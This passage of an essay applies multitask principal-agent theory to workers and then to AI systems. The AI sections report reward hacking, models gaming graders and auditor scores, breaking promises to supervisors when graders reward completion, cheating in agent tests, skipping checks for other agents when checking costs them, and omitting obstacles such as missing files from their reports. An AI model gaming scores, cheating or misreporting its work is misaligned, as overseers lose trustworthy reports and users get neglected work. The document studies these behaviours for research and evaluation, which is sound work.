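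Dumont and colleagues treated longer appointments as a sign of better care. Echevin, Fortin and Houndetoungan (2023), in *Healthcare Quality by Specialists Under a Mixed Compensation System*, looked instead at what happened to 320,441 patients between 1996 and 2016. In departments that had switched, the risk that a patient would return to the hospital within 30 days with the same diagnosis was 17.8% higher, and the risk of death within a year of going home was 6.2% higher. The effects grew with time:

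| Time since the department switched | Risk of readmission | Risk of death within a year of discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 years | +5%* | −3%* |
| 2–4 years | +25% | +2%* |
| 5–9 years | +22% | +8% |
| 10 years or more | +40% | +21% |

*\*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.*

Echevin and colleagues suggest that doctors with a guaranteed daily payment put less effort into treating patients and spent more time on other duties. Most follow-up visits also stopped earning a fee, which may have contributed. If they are right, weakening the reward for the measured work made the unmeasured part worse as well.

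The result is open to doubt because departments chose whether to switch, and those with sicker patients had more reason to. Echevin and colleagues adjusted for diagnosis, other illnesses, specialty and hospital, but they couldn't adjust separately for each department in each hospital. Echevin and Fortin's earlier study of a single hospital found no overall change in readmissions.

### Why the loss is large in some jobs and small in others

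Whether anyone sees the unrewarded work seems to matter most. Hossain and List had earlier tried output bonuses at one of the same Chinese factories, on tasks where managers could see the quality of the work, and found no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues point to a similar safeguard in Edward Lazear's study of windshield installers, who were paid piece rates but had to redo faulty work at their own cost.

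In an experiment, Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and Laszlo Sandor paid academic referees to meet a deadline. The referees got faster, and their recommendations to the journal's editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. But their reports to the papers' authors, who didn't know their names, became slightly shorter.

The editor didn't pay the referees for good recommendations, but reading them was apparently enough to keep the referees from neglecting their quality. The 1991 model leaves out this effect of being observed, so it probably overstates neglect in jobs where people care what the observer thinks or expect to work for the same employer again.

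How much people neglect unmeasured work also depends on whether it competes with measured work for time. In Fujian, a worker who stopped to check a part had less time to make the next one. In Kenya, teachers could add preparation sessions without giving up any lessons.

None of these studies isolates the effect of professional norms. In one experiment that Hong and colleagues cite, data-entry workers worked more accurately but no faster when paid a generous fixed wage, which suggests that people will put in unmeasured effort for an employer who treats them well. Doctors have strong professional norms, but if Echevin and colleagues are right, those norms didn't fully protect patients in Quebec.

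Short experiments may also miss slow changes. The Kenyan teachers responded more in the second year, after they had seen how the prizes worked, and in Quebec the harm to patients wasn't clear in the first two years. The Fujian bonus lasted about a day for each worker. Over a year, workers might have found more ways to cut corners, but customer complaints might have led the factories to inspect more.

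### Whether employers respond as the model predicts

Employers should weaken bonuses or change the job where important work is hard to measure. Anderson and Schmittlein found that electronics firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople where sales performance was hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two explanations. A firm can pay its own salespeople a weak commission, and it can forbid them to sell other companies' products.

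Anderson and Schmittlein's finding fits both explanations, but it also fits the older one-task theory, in which firms tie less pay to a measure simply because it is noisy. The finding therefore shows that measurement affects how firms organize selling, but not that firms are trying to prevent neglect of unmeasured work. Little newer evidence is available to settle the question. Hong and colleagues found very few studies of how the multitask problem affects contracts, and named Margaret Slade's 1996 study of contracts between firms as a notable exception.

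The factories in Fujian don't follow the model closely. Each uses one form of pay for most of its workers and usually chooses it to suit its main products, with hourly wages for production lines and piece rates for goods that workers make individually. The choice depends little on how closely the factory inspects a particular task. In busy seasons, some of these factories pay bonuses for exceeding an output target. Managers may be right not to worry about defects if the extra output is worth more than the extra defects cost.

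An employer that pays a fixed wage may not be doing so to protect unmeasured work. Kenyan teachers' pay depends mostly on education and experience, but Glewwe and colleagues write that strong union and civil-service protection makes teachers hard to fire and that headmasters gain little by enforcing attendance.

Quebec's government weakened doctors' incentive to bill for services, partly to encourage work that the fees had left unpaid. Before the reform, the doctors who later switched to the new scheme spent 8.3 hours a week on teaching and administration, against 6.2 for the others. So the weaker incentives went to people with more unmeasured work, much as in the model's division of jobs. But the doctors largely chose for themselves whether to switch. A department joined only if its members voted unanimously, and doctors who billed for many services had the most to lose from lower fees.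 None of these studies tests whether employers regroup tasks to separate the measurable ones from the rest.

### How people differ from the model's extreme case

None of these studies found neglect close to that in Holmstrom and Milgrom's remodeling example, where the builder stops all unmeasured work as soon as there is a bonus for speed. The workers in Fujian had a generous bonus and little reason to expect an inspection, yet they avoided more than 98% of the mistakes they could have made. Most people seem to neglect unmeasured work to some extent, mainly where nobody will notice, and a small minority cheat.

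This is too little neglect to support the first and fifth views for jobs in general. It may be enough in jobs where a single mistake is very damaging, but the Quebec evidence suggests that weakening the reward won't reliably make people more careful.

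## Whether the theory holds for AI systems that bear no cost of effort

The factory workers, teachers and doctors in these studies got tired and had other uses for their time. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus for one task draws effort away from another because of private costs like these. An AI system doesn't get tired, has no free time to protect and earns no wage. If the multitask problem comes only from the agent's private costs, it shouldn't arise with AI, and organizations would have one less reason to keep AI away from hard-to-measure work.

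### The case against applying the theory

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a principal doesn't need to pay a bonus if the agent shares the principal's objective, because the agent will divide its effort in the best way on a fixed wage. In their remodeling example, the builder neglects detail only when there is a bonus for speed. A company that uses an AI system pays it no bonus, so the company should be able to get careful work by asking for it.

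Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) build this difference into a model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, where a principal can let either a person or an AI system make a decision. The AI system's choice is closer to what the principal wants, but the person needs a reason to put effort into finding out which option is best. A principal who wants that effort is more likely to let the person decide, because having authority motivates the person.

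Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, raised broader doubts in response to the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* on Overcoming Bias that fears of disaster from AI agents don't fit the large literature on how agents fail their principals. Carlier and Davidson found that the literature provides little evidence either way. Its results depend heavily on the details of each model, so they may not carry over to a new kind of agent. Most models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they exclude harmful actions that the principal didn't foresee. After a long search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal is worse at reasoning than the agent.

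Some researchers think an AI system's lack of a wage matters less than its lack of an effort cost. The system might value something else, such as computing power, which an economic model could treat as its pay. But this applies only if the system wants something for itself, and the multitask problem can arise even if it doesn't.

### The designer's goal and the score

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, accept that an AI system and its designer share a goal in principle, since the designer sets it. But the designer has to express that goal as a reward function, a rule for scoring what the system does, and training optimizes the system for that score. Where the rule and the goal differ, the system behaves like an agent with its own interests. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system drove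 in circles collecting points without finishing the race.

The multitask result can be applied directly to a self-driving car. A designer can easily reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but can't easily reward it for making room for other drivers. A strong reward for speed may therefore make the car less considerate, and the designer may do better to weaken that reward or leave it out. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the same advice about teachers, with pay in the role that the training score plays here.

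AI systems could also neglect more of what isn't measured than people do. Someone paid for each box they carry across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if their contract doesn't mention vases, because law, custom and conscience discourage them from breaking it. A robot trained only on the number of boxes it moves has no such reason to avoid the vase. Current language models are less prone to this problem because they learn from a vast amount of human writing before anyone scores their work. Experiments are needed to determine how much of this background they retain after training on those scores.

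The theory doesn't strictly need an agent who dislikes work. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) proposes applying it to groups of AI agents when the agents know things the principal doesn't and have goals that conflict with the principal's. A faulty training score can produce that conflict.

### Limited computation in place of effort

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, by Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang, replaces the cost of effort with a limit on computation. An AI system has only so many steps to spend on a job, and a step that it spends on one part isn't available for another. The system divides a budget $B$ among several qualities of the work and acts as if it were maximizing

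$$\sum_i \tilde{w}_i\, g_i(e_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i e_i \le B$$

Here $e_i$ is the effort that goes into quality $i$, $g_i$ is how much of the quality that effort produces, and $\tilde{w}_i$ is the weight the quality has in the system's behavior. That weight depends on the true value of the quality, $w_i$, and on its weight in the score, $r_i$:

$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the score covers it} \\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

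The share of behavior that the score drives is $\lambda$, and the principal's real objective drives the rest.

Take a financial report that needs correct figures and a clear explanation. Both are worth 1 per unit, effort $e$ on either produces $\sqrt{e}$ units, and the budget is 1. The score covers only the figures, with a weight of 1, and drives half of the behavior. The figures then have a weight of 1 and the explanation a weight of 0.5. The system balances the two where

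$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{e_1}} = \frac{0.5}{2\sqrt{e_2}}$$

This gives $e_2 = e_1/4$, so 0.8 of the budget goes to the figures and 0.2 to the explanation. The report is worth $\sqrt{0.8} + \sqrt{0.2} = 1.34$. An even split would make it worth 1.41, so the loss is about 5%.

The loss is small, even though the explanation gets less than half the effort it should, because in this example the first bit of effort on either quality achieves a lot. If a report were useless without both qualities, so that its value was the product of the two outputs, the same split would lose 20% of that value.

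Doubling the budget leaves the shares and the 5% loss unchanged, but raises the effort spent on the explanation from 0.2 units to 0.4. A budget of 2.5 would raise it to 0.5, as much as under an even split of the original budget. An employer can't give a teacher two and a half times as many hours in the day, but a company can often buy more computation. If computation is cheap, the company can get a decent explanation despite the distortion.

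Extra computation helps more if the score has a maximum. Wang and Huang assume that more effort always improves every quality, but once all the figures are right, further work on them gains nothing. If getting them right takes 0.8 units of effort, a system with a budget of 2 units has 1.2 left for the explanation.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, presents a related model in which the system can take resources away from whatever the score leaves out. The result is much bleaker, because under some conditions further optimization makes the principal worse off without limit. The harm therefore depends heavily on whether the system merely pays too little attention to an unscored quality or can gain by using it up, as a piece-rate worker can by wearing out a shared machine.

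Wang and Huang also predict that AI agents will neglect more of their work as they get more tools. They count one quality for each tool and one for each pair of tools that have to work together. If every pair matters, ten tools give 55 qualities and twenty give 210. A developer who can check five qualities per tool covers 50 of the 55, but only 100 of the 210. The prediction is still untested, but researchers should be able to test it by giving the same model more tools and grading the parts of its work that the score doesn't cover.

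### Whether every single score distorts

Wang and Huang argue that a developer cannot avoid listing every way the tools might interact by grading the whole result instead. A single score, they say, compresses all the qualities into one number, so the system can improve in only one direction and the developer does not control anything else.

A system driven entirely by a single score does not necessarily neglect part of its task. Suppose the financial report's score equals its true value, $\sqrt{e_1} + \sqrt{e_2}$. A system that maximizes this score will split its budget evenly between $e_1$ and $e_2$. The principal's objective in Wang and Huang's model is also a single number. A single measure is enough if it rewards effort in the right direction, as in Baker's account of good measures.

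The proof assumes that some valuable quality has no effect on the score, and it follows that the system puts too little effort into that quality. The proof does not show that any particular score omits a valuable quality. But nobody has a score equal to true value for work such as corporate strategy, so the warning is still reasonable for the work that matters most here.

### Habits that take no computation to avoid

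Some good behavior takes an AI system almost no computation. Telling a user that a file was missing, for example, takes one sentence. A system that leaves that sentence out may have learned to do so in training, and a shortage of computation is unlikely to be the reason.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes how selection can stand in for pay, since training keeps the rewarded attempts and a customer gives the next job to the AI agent that completed the last one. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution:

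$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s)$$

$T$ is the average amount of a trait, $s$ is the amount in a particular attempt, and $\omega$ is how strongly training favors that attempt. Suppose a model mentions obstacles in half of its attempts. Those attempts score 0.6 on average, while the others score 0.8 because they look more successful. If training favors attempts in proportion to their scores, the share that mention obstacles falls from 50% to 43% in one round.

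Training by selection removes a good habit only if attempts that show the habit tend to score lower than attempts that don't. If they tend to score higher, the habit becomes more common, and if both kinds of attempt score the same, it stays as common as before. When computation is limited, however, a system neglects anything the score leaves out.

This approach can predict some of what happens in real training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used the spread of scores at the start of reinforcement learning to predict how much each part of the reward would rise. Across 318 training runs, the predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. The report also found that how common a behavior is can change greatly during reinforcement learning, so its frequency beforehand is not enough to predict the outcome.

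An unscored quality can also improve. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. The model learned to game the first two scores they tried. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and included harmless targets to discourage false alarms. Audit quality reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the stronger Opus 4.6. The investigations' realism rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although it wasn't rewarded separately. The judge may have rewarded realism indirectly by preferring realistic investigations.

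Developers may even be able to train good habits on work they can score and have those habits carry over to other work. OpenAI reported that this happened for traits like truthfulness. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, and also found improvements in areas they had held out of training, but their results with other models were much weaker. If the method becomes reliable, training on measurable work will sometimes improve conduct on work that nobody measures.

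### Whether models learn to follow the grader

It is hard to tell whether a model is serving its users or pursuing a high score, because its behavior looks the same whenever the score rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what the model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Each copy then did coding tasks in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work.

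They used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. The late version broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so it already behaved much as if completion were what mattered. On 14 other coding tests, which used neutral style choices such as single or double quotation marks, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users and developers.

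This looks a lot like the multitask problem. Graders usually reward finishing the task, and the late version was honest mainly when it had learned that honesty was rewarded too. But the result comes from one training run and concerns unfinished versions of o3, not the model OpenAI released. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect.

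How varied the training was might explain the difference between o3 and Olmo 3, but this is untested. Training on medicine doesn't reinforce a trick that works only in programming, but it can reinforce working out what the grader rewards, which can help with both. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified model to show how more varied training could therefore favor reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, describes a more general way to measure which training pressures spread a trait, and makes the same prediction for a fixed amount of computation.

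A model can seek reward without reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that a model may refrain from cheating because it expects the grader to notice. Its work would be fine, but it would lose that reason not to cheat when nobody is checking. An organization could safely give such a model measurable work and still have good reason not to let it do work that can't be measured unsupervised.

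### Cheating and unreported obstacles in current models

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for AI agents in 25 test scenarios, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

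None of these models gets tired, so fatigue can't explain why the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Even the rates for Google's two models differ nearly eightfold. Training probably matters a good deal, though the models also differ in ability. The lowest rates may be slightly too low, since OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced results on similar tests.

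Cheating is also different from neglect, as it was with the Greenville teacher. A model that never cheats can still write a poor explanation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) gives evidence closer to neglect. The two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

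Reporting an obstacle takes little computation, so the omissions more likely came from a trained habit than from saving effort. Perhaps graders gave higher scores to work that seemed complete. The tests recorded what the models did but not why, so this is a guess. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests that the models were able to report obstacles.

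### The supplier still pays for computation

Although a model bears no cost of effort, the company that runs it pays for every step. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) argue that these expenses recreate the effort problem. A supplier that charges by the amount of text earns more from wordy answers, and one that charges a flat subscription profits more from answers that are cheap to produce. The client usually can't see how much work went into an answer.

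Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen treat a decline in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as early evidence that AI agents act as if they were saving their supplier money. Claude Code became worse at complex engineering tasks, which its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed to two changes: the model now decided how long to think, and a new effort setting defaulted to medium. But Anthropic made these changes itself, partly to give faster answers, so the episode shows only that suppliers economize. The ordinary theory still applies in that case, because the supplier can be treated as the agent.

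A client can respond by paying for results. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a calculation in which a supplier secretly chooses among three models and the client wants it to use the best one. The client pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it, and $0.47 for a short answer that passes an inspection. This contract leaves the client 14% better off than the best simpler contract. However, the supplier in this calculation can change only the model, while a real supplier could also easily pad its answers.

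### What a weaker bonus would be

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy for the neglect of unmeasured work is a weaker bonus. The nearest equivalent in Wang and Huang's model is a lower $\lambda$, which makes the system's behavior depend less on the score. The best value of $\lambda$ in their model is zero, because the amount of effort is fixed and the score can only distort how the system divides it.

This leaves out the reason developers use scores, which is that training against them makes models more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training increases the model's skill at both parts of the financial report by up to 20%, in proportion to $\lambda$:

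| $\lambda$ | Skill | Share of value kept despite the uneven split | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.05 | 99% | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 95% | 1.04 |
| 0.75 | 1.15 | 86% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 71% | 0.85 |

The result is best when $\lambda$ is about 0.4. As with the teacher's bonus, some weight on the score is better than none, but too much does more harm than good.

A developer can weaken the score's influence by stopping training earlier. This would have helped the medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak judge, since its performance on a separate benchmark peaked partway through. A developer can also penalize the model for drifting from its original behavior. With a penalty of $\beta$ per unit of drift, in the standard measure, the ideal outcome of training is

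$$p(\text{answer}) \propto p_0(\text{answer})\; e^{\text{score}/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the original probability of the answer. Here $1/\beta$ plays the part of incentive strength. If the original model cuts corners in 10% of its answers, and this raises the score by one point, the share rises to 23% when $\beta$ is 1 and to 86% when $\beta$ is 0.25. A strong penalty therefore limits the damage from a bad score. But it holds back improvements just as much, since an excellent new method that also started at 10% and scored one point more would spread no faster.

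Instructions are another option. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat rules as substitutes for rewards when performance is hard to measure, and the instructions in Codex worked similarly. Most organizations that use AI can write instructions but can't change the training. A school can drop a bad bonus scheme the next year, but a company that uses someone else's model has to work with the behavior that the developer's scores have already produced.

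### Whether copies of a model are separate jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom would also give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different workers. A company can do something like this in seconds by starting a second copy of the same model. If limited computation causes the neglect, this should work. Giving one copy half the computation for the figures and the other copy half for the explanation restores the even split and recovers the lost 5%.

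Splitting tasks between two copies of a model doesn't help much with a trained habit, because both copies have it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's two workers are also identical, but their employer can give one a strong bonus and the other a weak one. Two copies of a model have been through the same training with the same scores. To create separate incentives, a developer would have to train two versions differently, or the company deploying them would have to use models with different training.

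Copies may also neglect each other's work if they have separate goals. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested this with a game in which each AI agent could collect a reward for its own task or pay to uncover a danger in another agent's case. When the price of checking rose from 0.15 to 0.40, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of checking fell from 98.9% to 4.4%.

In a more controlled version, each check gained the team 1, but the agent that checked received only a share of that gain. To check, the agent had to pay the price and give up a reward of 0.35. At a price of 0.10, an agent gained from checking only if its share was more than 45%, even though the team always gained from a check. GPT-5.6 Sol followed this calculation almost exactly. Across all the prices, it never checked when its share was just below the break-even point and always checked when its share was just above.

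Other models were more generous. Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the decisions where checking lowered its own payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%, even though both understood the payoffs. But Fable 5 was less generous in the first version of the game, where its checking rate fell to 5.6% at a price of only 0.15.

The experiment shows that some models will act on a private cost if someone gives them one. It doesn't show that models dislike effort, because the costs in this game were points described in the instructions. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn against rewarding people for their own projects when it is hard to tell what each person contributes to the team. Individual rewards are easy to avoid with copies of an AI system, because the copies will work without them.

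## Whether the hard-to-measure part of a job can be split off

Giving the measurable work to an AI system and the rest to a person works only if the two kinds of work can be separated, as they can in some jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that a factory can have one worker run a machine and another maintain it, and that a school might use different teachers, at different times of day, for basic skills and for higher-level thinking. But speed and care can't always be assigned to different people, as their example of the hurried factory worker showed, because care is part of how the worker makes each piece.

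An employer can have someone else supply the care afterward by inspecting and repairing the work. Suppose a job takes a person $h$ minutes to do alone, and $f$ minutes to check and finish after an AI system has attempted it. Ignoring the cost of the AI system, the split is worthwhile if $f$ is less than $h$. If the checker ends up redoing the work, $f$ is larger than $h$ and the employer would have done better not to split the job.

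### Passing tests and getting code accepted

Software is a good place to study this question because tests measure whether code works on the cases tested, and people separately judge the code as a whole. In an open-source project, anyone can propose a change, and the maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official code.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects. Each task had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours. In 38% of attempts, the agent's code passed the original developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see. METR's researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and concluded that none was fit to merge as it stood.

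| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as brittle or unreadable code | 64% | 50% |

Only the first row differs much between the columns, so passing the tests did little to predict the other four qualities. But four attempts is a tiny sample. If half of all test-passing code were good enough to merge, four in a row would still fall short of that standard one time in sixteen.

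The researchers also estimated how long a person would need to fix each attempt. The average was 42 minutes, or 26 minutes for the attempts that had passed the tests. The original developers had needed 78 minutes to do the tasks from scratch, so $f$ is about half of $h$, and on these figures the split works quite well. But METR calls the estimates very rough, and the researchers made them with a finished human version to compare against, which a programmer at work wouldn't have. The tasks came from an experiment in early 2025 in which METR found that experienced developers took longer when they used AI. The saving may disappear once somebody has to find the problems as well as fix them.

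METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with actual maintainers as the reviewers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models from 2024 and 2025, without knowing which changes came from AI. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers would have merged only about half of those 265, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

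METR mixed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before in with the AI-written ones, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this, METR counts an AI acceptance rate of 34% as 50%. The maintainers' verdict therefore covers more of what matters than the tests do, but it is much noisier. Training a model on single verdicts would reward a fair amount of luck.

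Some changes were rejected only for bad style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't solve the problem, and ideally the tests would have caught these faults. METR doesn't think the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after the first review. Better instructions would probably have fixed many of the faults.

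This study doesn't clearly show whether the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions is closing. The models improved faster on tests than on maintainers' decisions, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error is 5.5. When only the best models of their time are included, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and it is reversed in one of the three projects. The comparison between successive models is more suggestive. Maintainers accepted hardly more changes from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the newer model's changes passed the tests and failed only on code quality. The next model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, mostly improved the code quality. The measured part seems to have improved first and the rest one model later, but two steps aren't enough to establish a pattern, and all of these models were out of date by December 2026.

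### Turning a maintainer's judgment into a score

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to write down what maintainers look for. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 of the projects' developers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. A change scores zero if it fails a blocking criterion, meaning one that would make a maintainer refuse to merge it. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

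Several of the qualities that METR's tests missed can be checked with some ingenuity. The grader checks whether an agent's tests are useful by running them on the original, broken code, where they should fail. Another check limits which files the agent may change and by how much. A language model assesses readability and style against the maintainer's written criteria, though such judges have the weaknesses described under the second view.

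Lu and colleagues give an example of what remains hard. The task was to create one function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in the program. Where a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly to the same place. The user sees the same text either way. But if a programmer later changes the function so that warnings also go to a log file, only the first line of each warning will get there. A test of what the program prints today can't catch this, and a reviewer who does catch it has to go back through the warnings and rewrite them, which is the work the model was supposed to do.

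Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. It puts particular weight on thoroughness, meaning things a good programmer would do without being told. Someone might report a bug in one part of the code, for example, when a neighboring part has the same bug. A thorough agent fixes both. These are some of the launch scores:

| Model | Older version (1.1) | Newer version (2.0) | Drop |
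|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

The eight models that Cognition compared lie within 11 points of each other on the older version and are spread over 28 points on the newer one. Models that seem nearly interchangeable when the requirements are lighter can therefore differ a great deal when more is left for them to infer. (The larger tasks probably account for some of this too.)

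Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a best score of 49.1%, for Fable 5.2. A change can clear every criterion that would block a maintainer from merging it and still lose points for style, so the share of changes that clear those criteria must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher. In June, the best model had scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks of the first version. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the later benchmark is harder, so AI systems have clearly become better at the qualities that ordinary tests miss. To know whether they now do as well on those qualities as on ordinary tests, one would need to see how many of the same changes pass ordinary tests alone.

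This kind of judgment still takes too much time for a company to apply to every change in its own code. A maintainer can reasonably spend 40 hours on a task that will be used to grade every new model for a year, but not on checking a single change that takes an afternoon to write. For everyday work, the company has to hope that the good habits models learn on graded tasks carry over, and have somebody read the code where it matters.

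### Projects that people judge as a whole

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People judge each project as a whole, rather than by separate criteria, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version as commissioned work. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5.2 now succeeds on 41.3%.

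This weighs against the view that AI will stay on the measurable part of a job. No program can grade an animation the way it grades a sum, yet AI systems have gone from failing at almost all of this work to doing a large minority of it, without anyone first separating out the measurable part. If that continues, the question of how to divide such jobs may stop mattering, because nothing will be left for a second worker to do. For now, a client would still reject almost three in five of the AI's projects, and so has to check every one. Clients can also judge this kind of work by looking at it, which isn't true of a hiring decision or a company's strategy.

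Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a case where the split failed. A staff writer at Epoch, a research organization that tracks AI progress, had Claude Opus 4.5 write a newsletter article from data the writer supplied. The draft looked passable, but it left out some of the survey questions and gave unsupported explanations. The writer made about forty comments over two rounds, which fixed some problems but introduced others, until starting over seemed easier. In the terms used above, $f$ had grown larger than $h$. Each error was small, but the writer could find them only by thinking through the whole article, which is most of the work of writing one.

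That was in February, with a model that several others have since replaced. The writer gave AI a 5% chance of doing the task by the end of 2026 and even odds by about the start of 2029. Another of the writer's examples should date less quickly. Epoch's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If an AI system wrote better questions, the interviewer would still need to understand them well enough to follow up on the answers. I suspect some of this understanding comes from writing the questions, in which case skipping that preparation would make the interview worse.

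### Customer service at Klarna

Customer service seems easier to divide, because the employer can split it by customer, giving the simple questions to an AI system and the difficult ones to people. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, did this on a large scale. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, which was two thirds of its customer service chats and, by Klarna's estimate, the work of 700 full-time employees. Customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers were about as satisfied as with human staff.

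In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was lower quality. Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person if they wanted one. It also kept expanding its AI assistant, which by its own account was doing the work of 853 employees in November 2025.

The 2024 figures covered speed, repeat contacts and average satisfaction. Siemiatkowski complained about quality in general and gave no figure, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the service had become or for whom. A decline in quality can easily be missed in an average. If nine customers in ten are slightly happier with a quick answer and the tenth has a serious problem that nobody deals with, average satisfaction may not change.

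Counting conversations can also exaggerate how much of the job an AI system has taken over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff used to spend 5 minutes on each simple question and 23 minutes on each difficult one, and that two thirds of the questions were simple. The average was 11 minutes. An AI system that answers all the simple questions handles two thirds of the conversations but removes only about 30% of the staff's work.

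The split also depends on someone noticing which questions are difficult. A customer who asks to postpone a payment may just want a new date, or may have lost a job and be about to miss several payments. An experienced employee might be able to tell which from how the customer writes. If the AI system can't, it will change the date, record a success, and never pass the case on. Letting customers ask for a person only helps those who know they need one.

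### The missing junior loop

Even a split that works today may not last if, as Tomašev and colleagues warn, people lose the routine practice their judgment depends on. Catalini and colleagues call this problem the "missing junior loop". In their model, people build expertise through routine work. If AI takes over that work, experts keep retiring and nobody replaces them. People then have less experience, so they find each check harder, just as there is more AI work to check.

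A firm that stops hiring juniors could take years to notice that it is running short of senior reviewers. Suppose it has 40 of them, two retire each year, and a junior takes five years to train as a replacement. The firm saves on junior salaries at once, and the juniors already in training replace the retirees for five years. After fifteen years, it has 20 reviewers left. It could hire experienced people from its rivals, but only while the rivals keep training them, and every firm has the same reason to leave the training to others.

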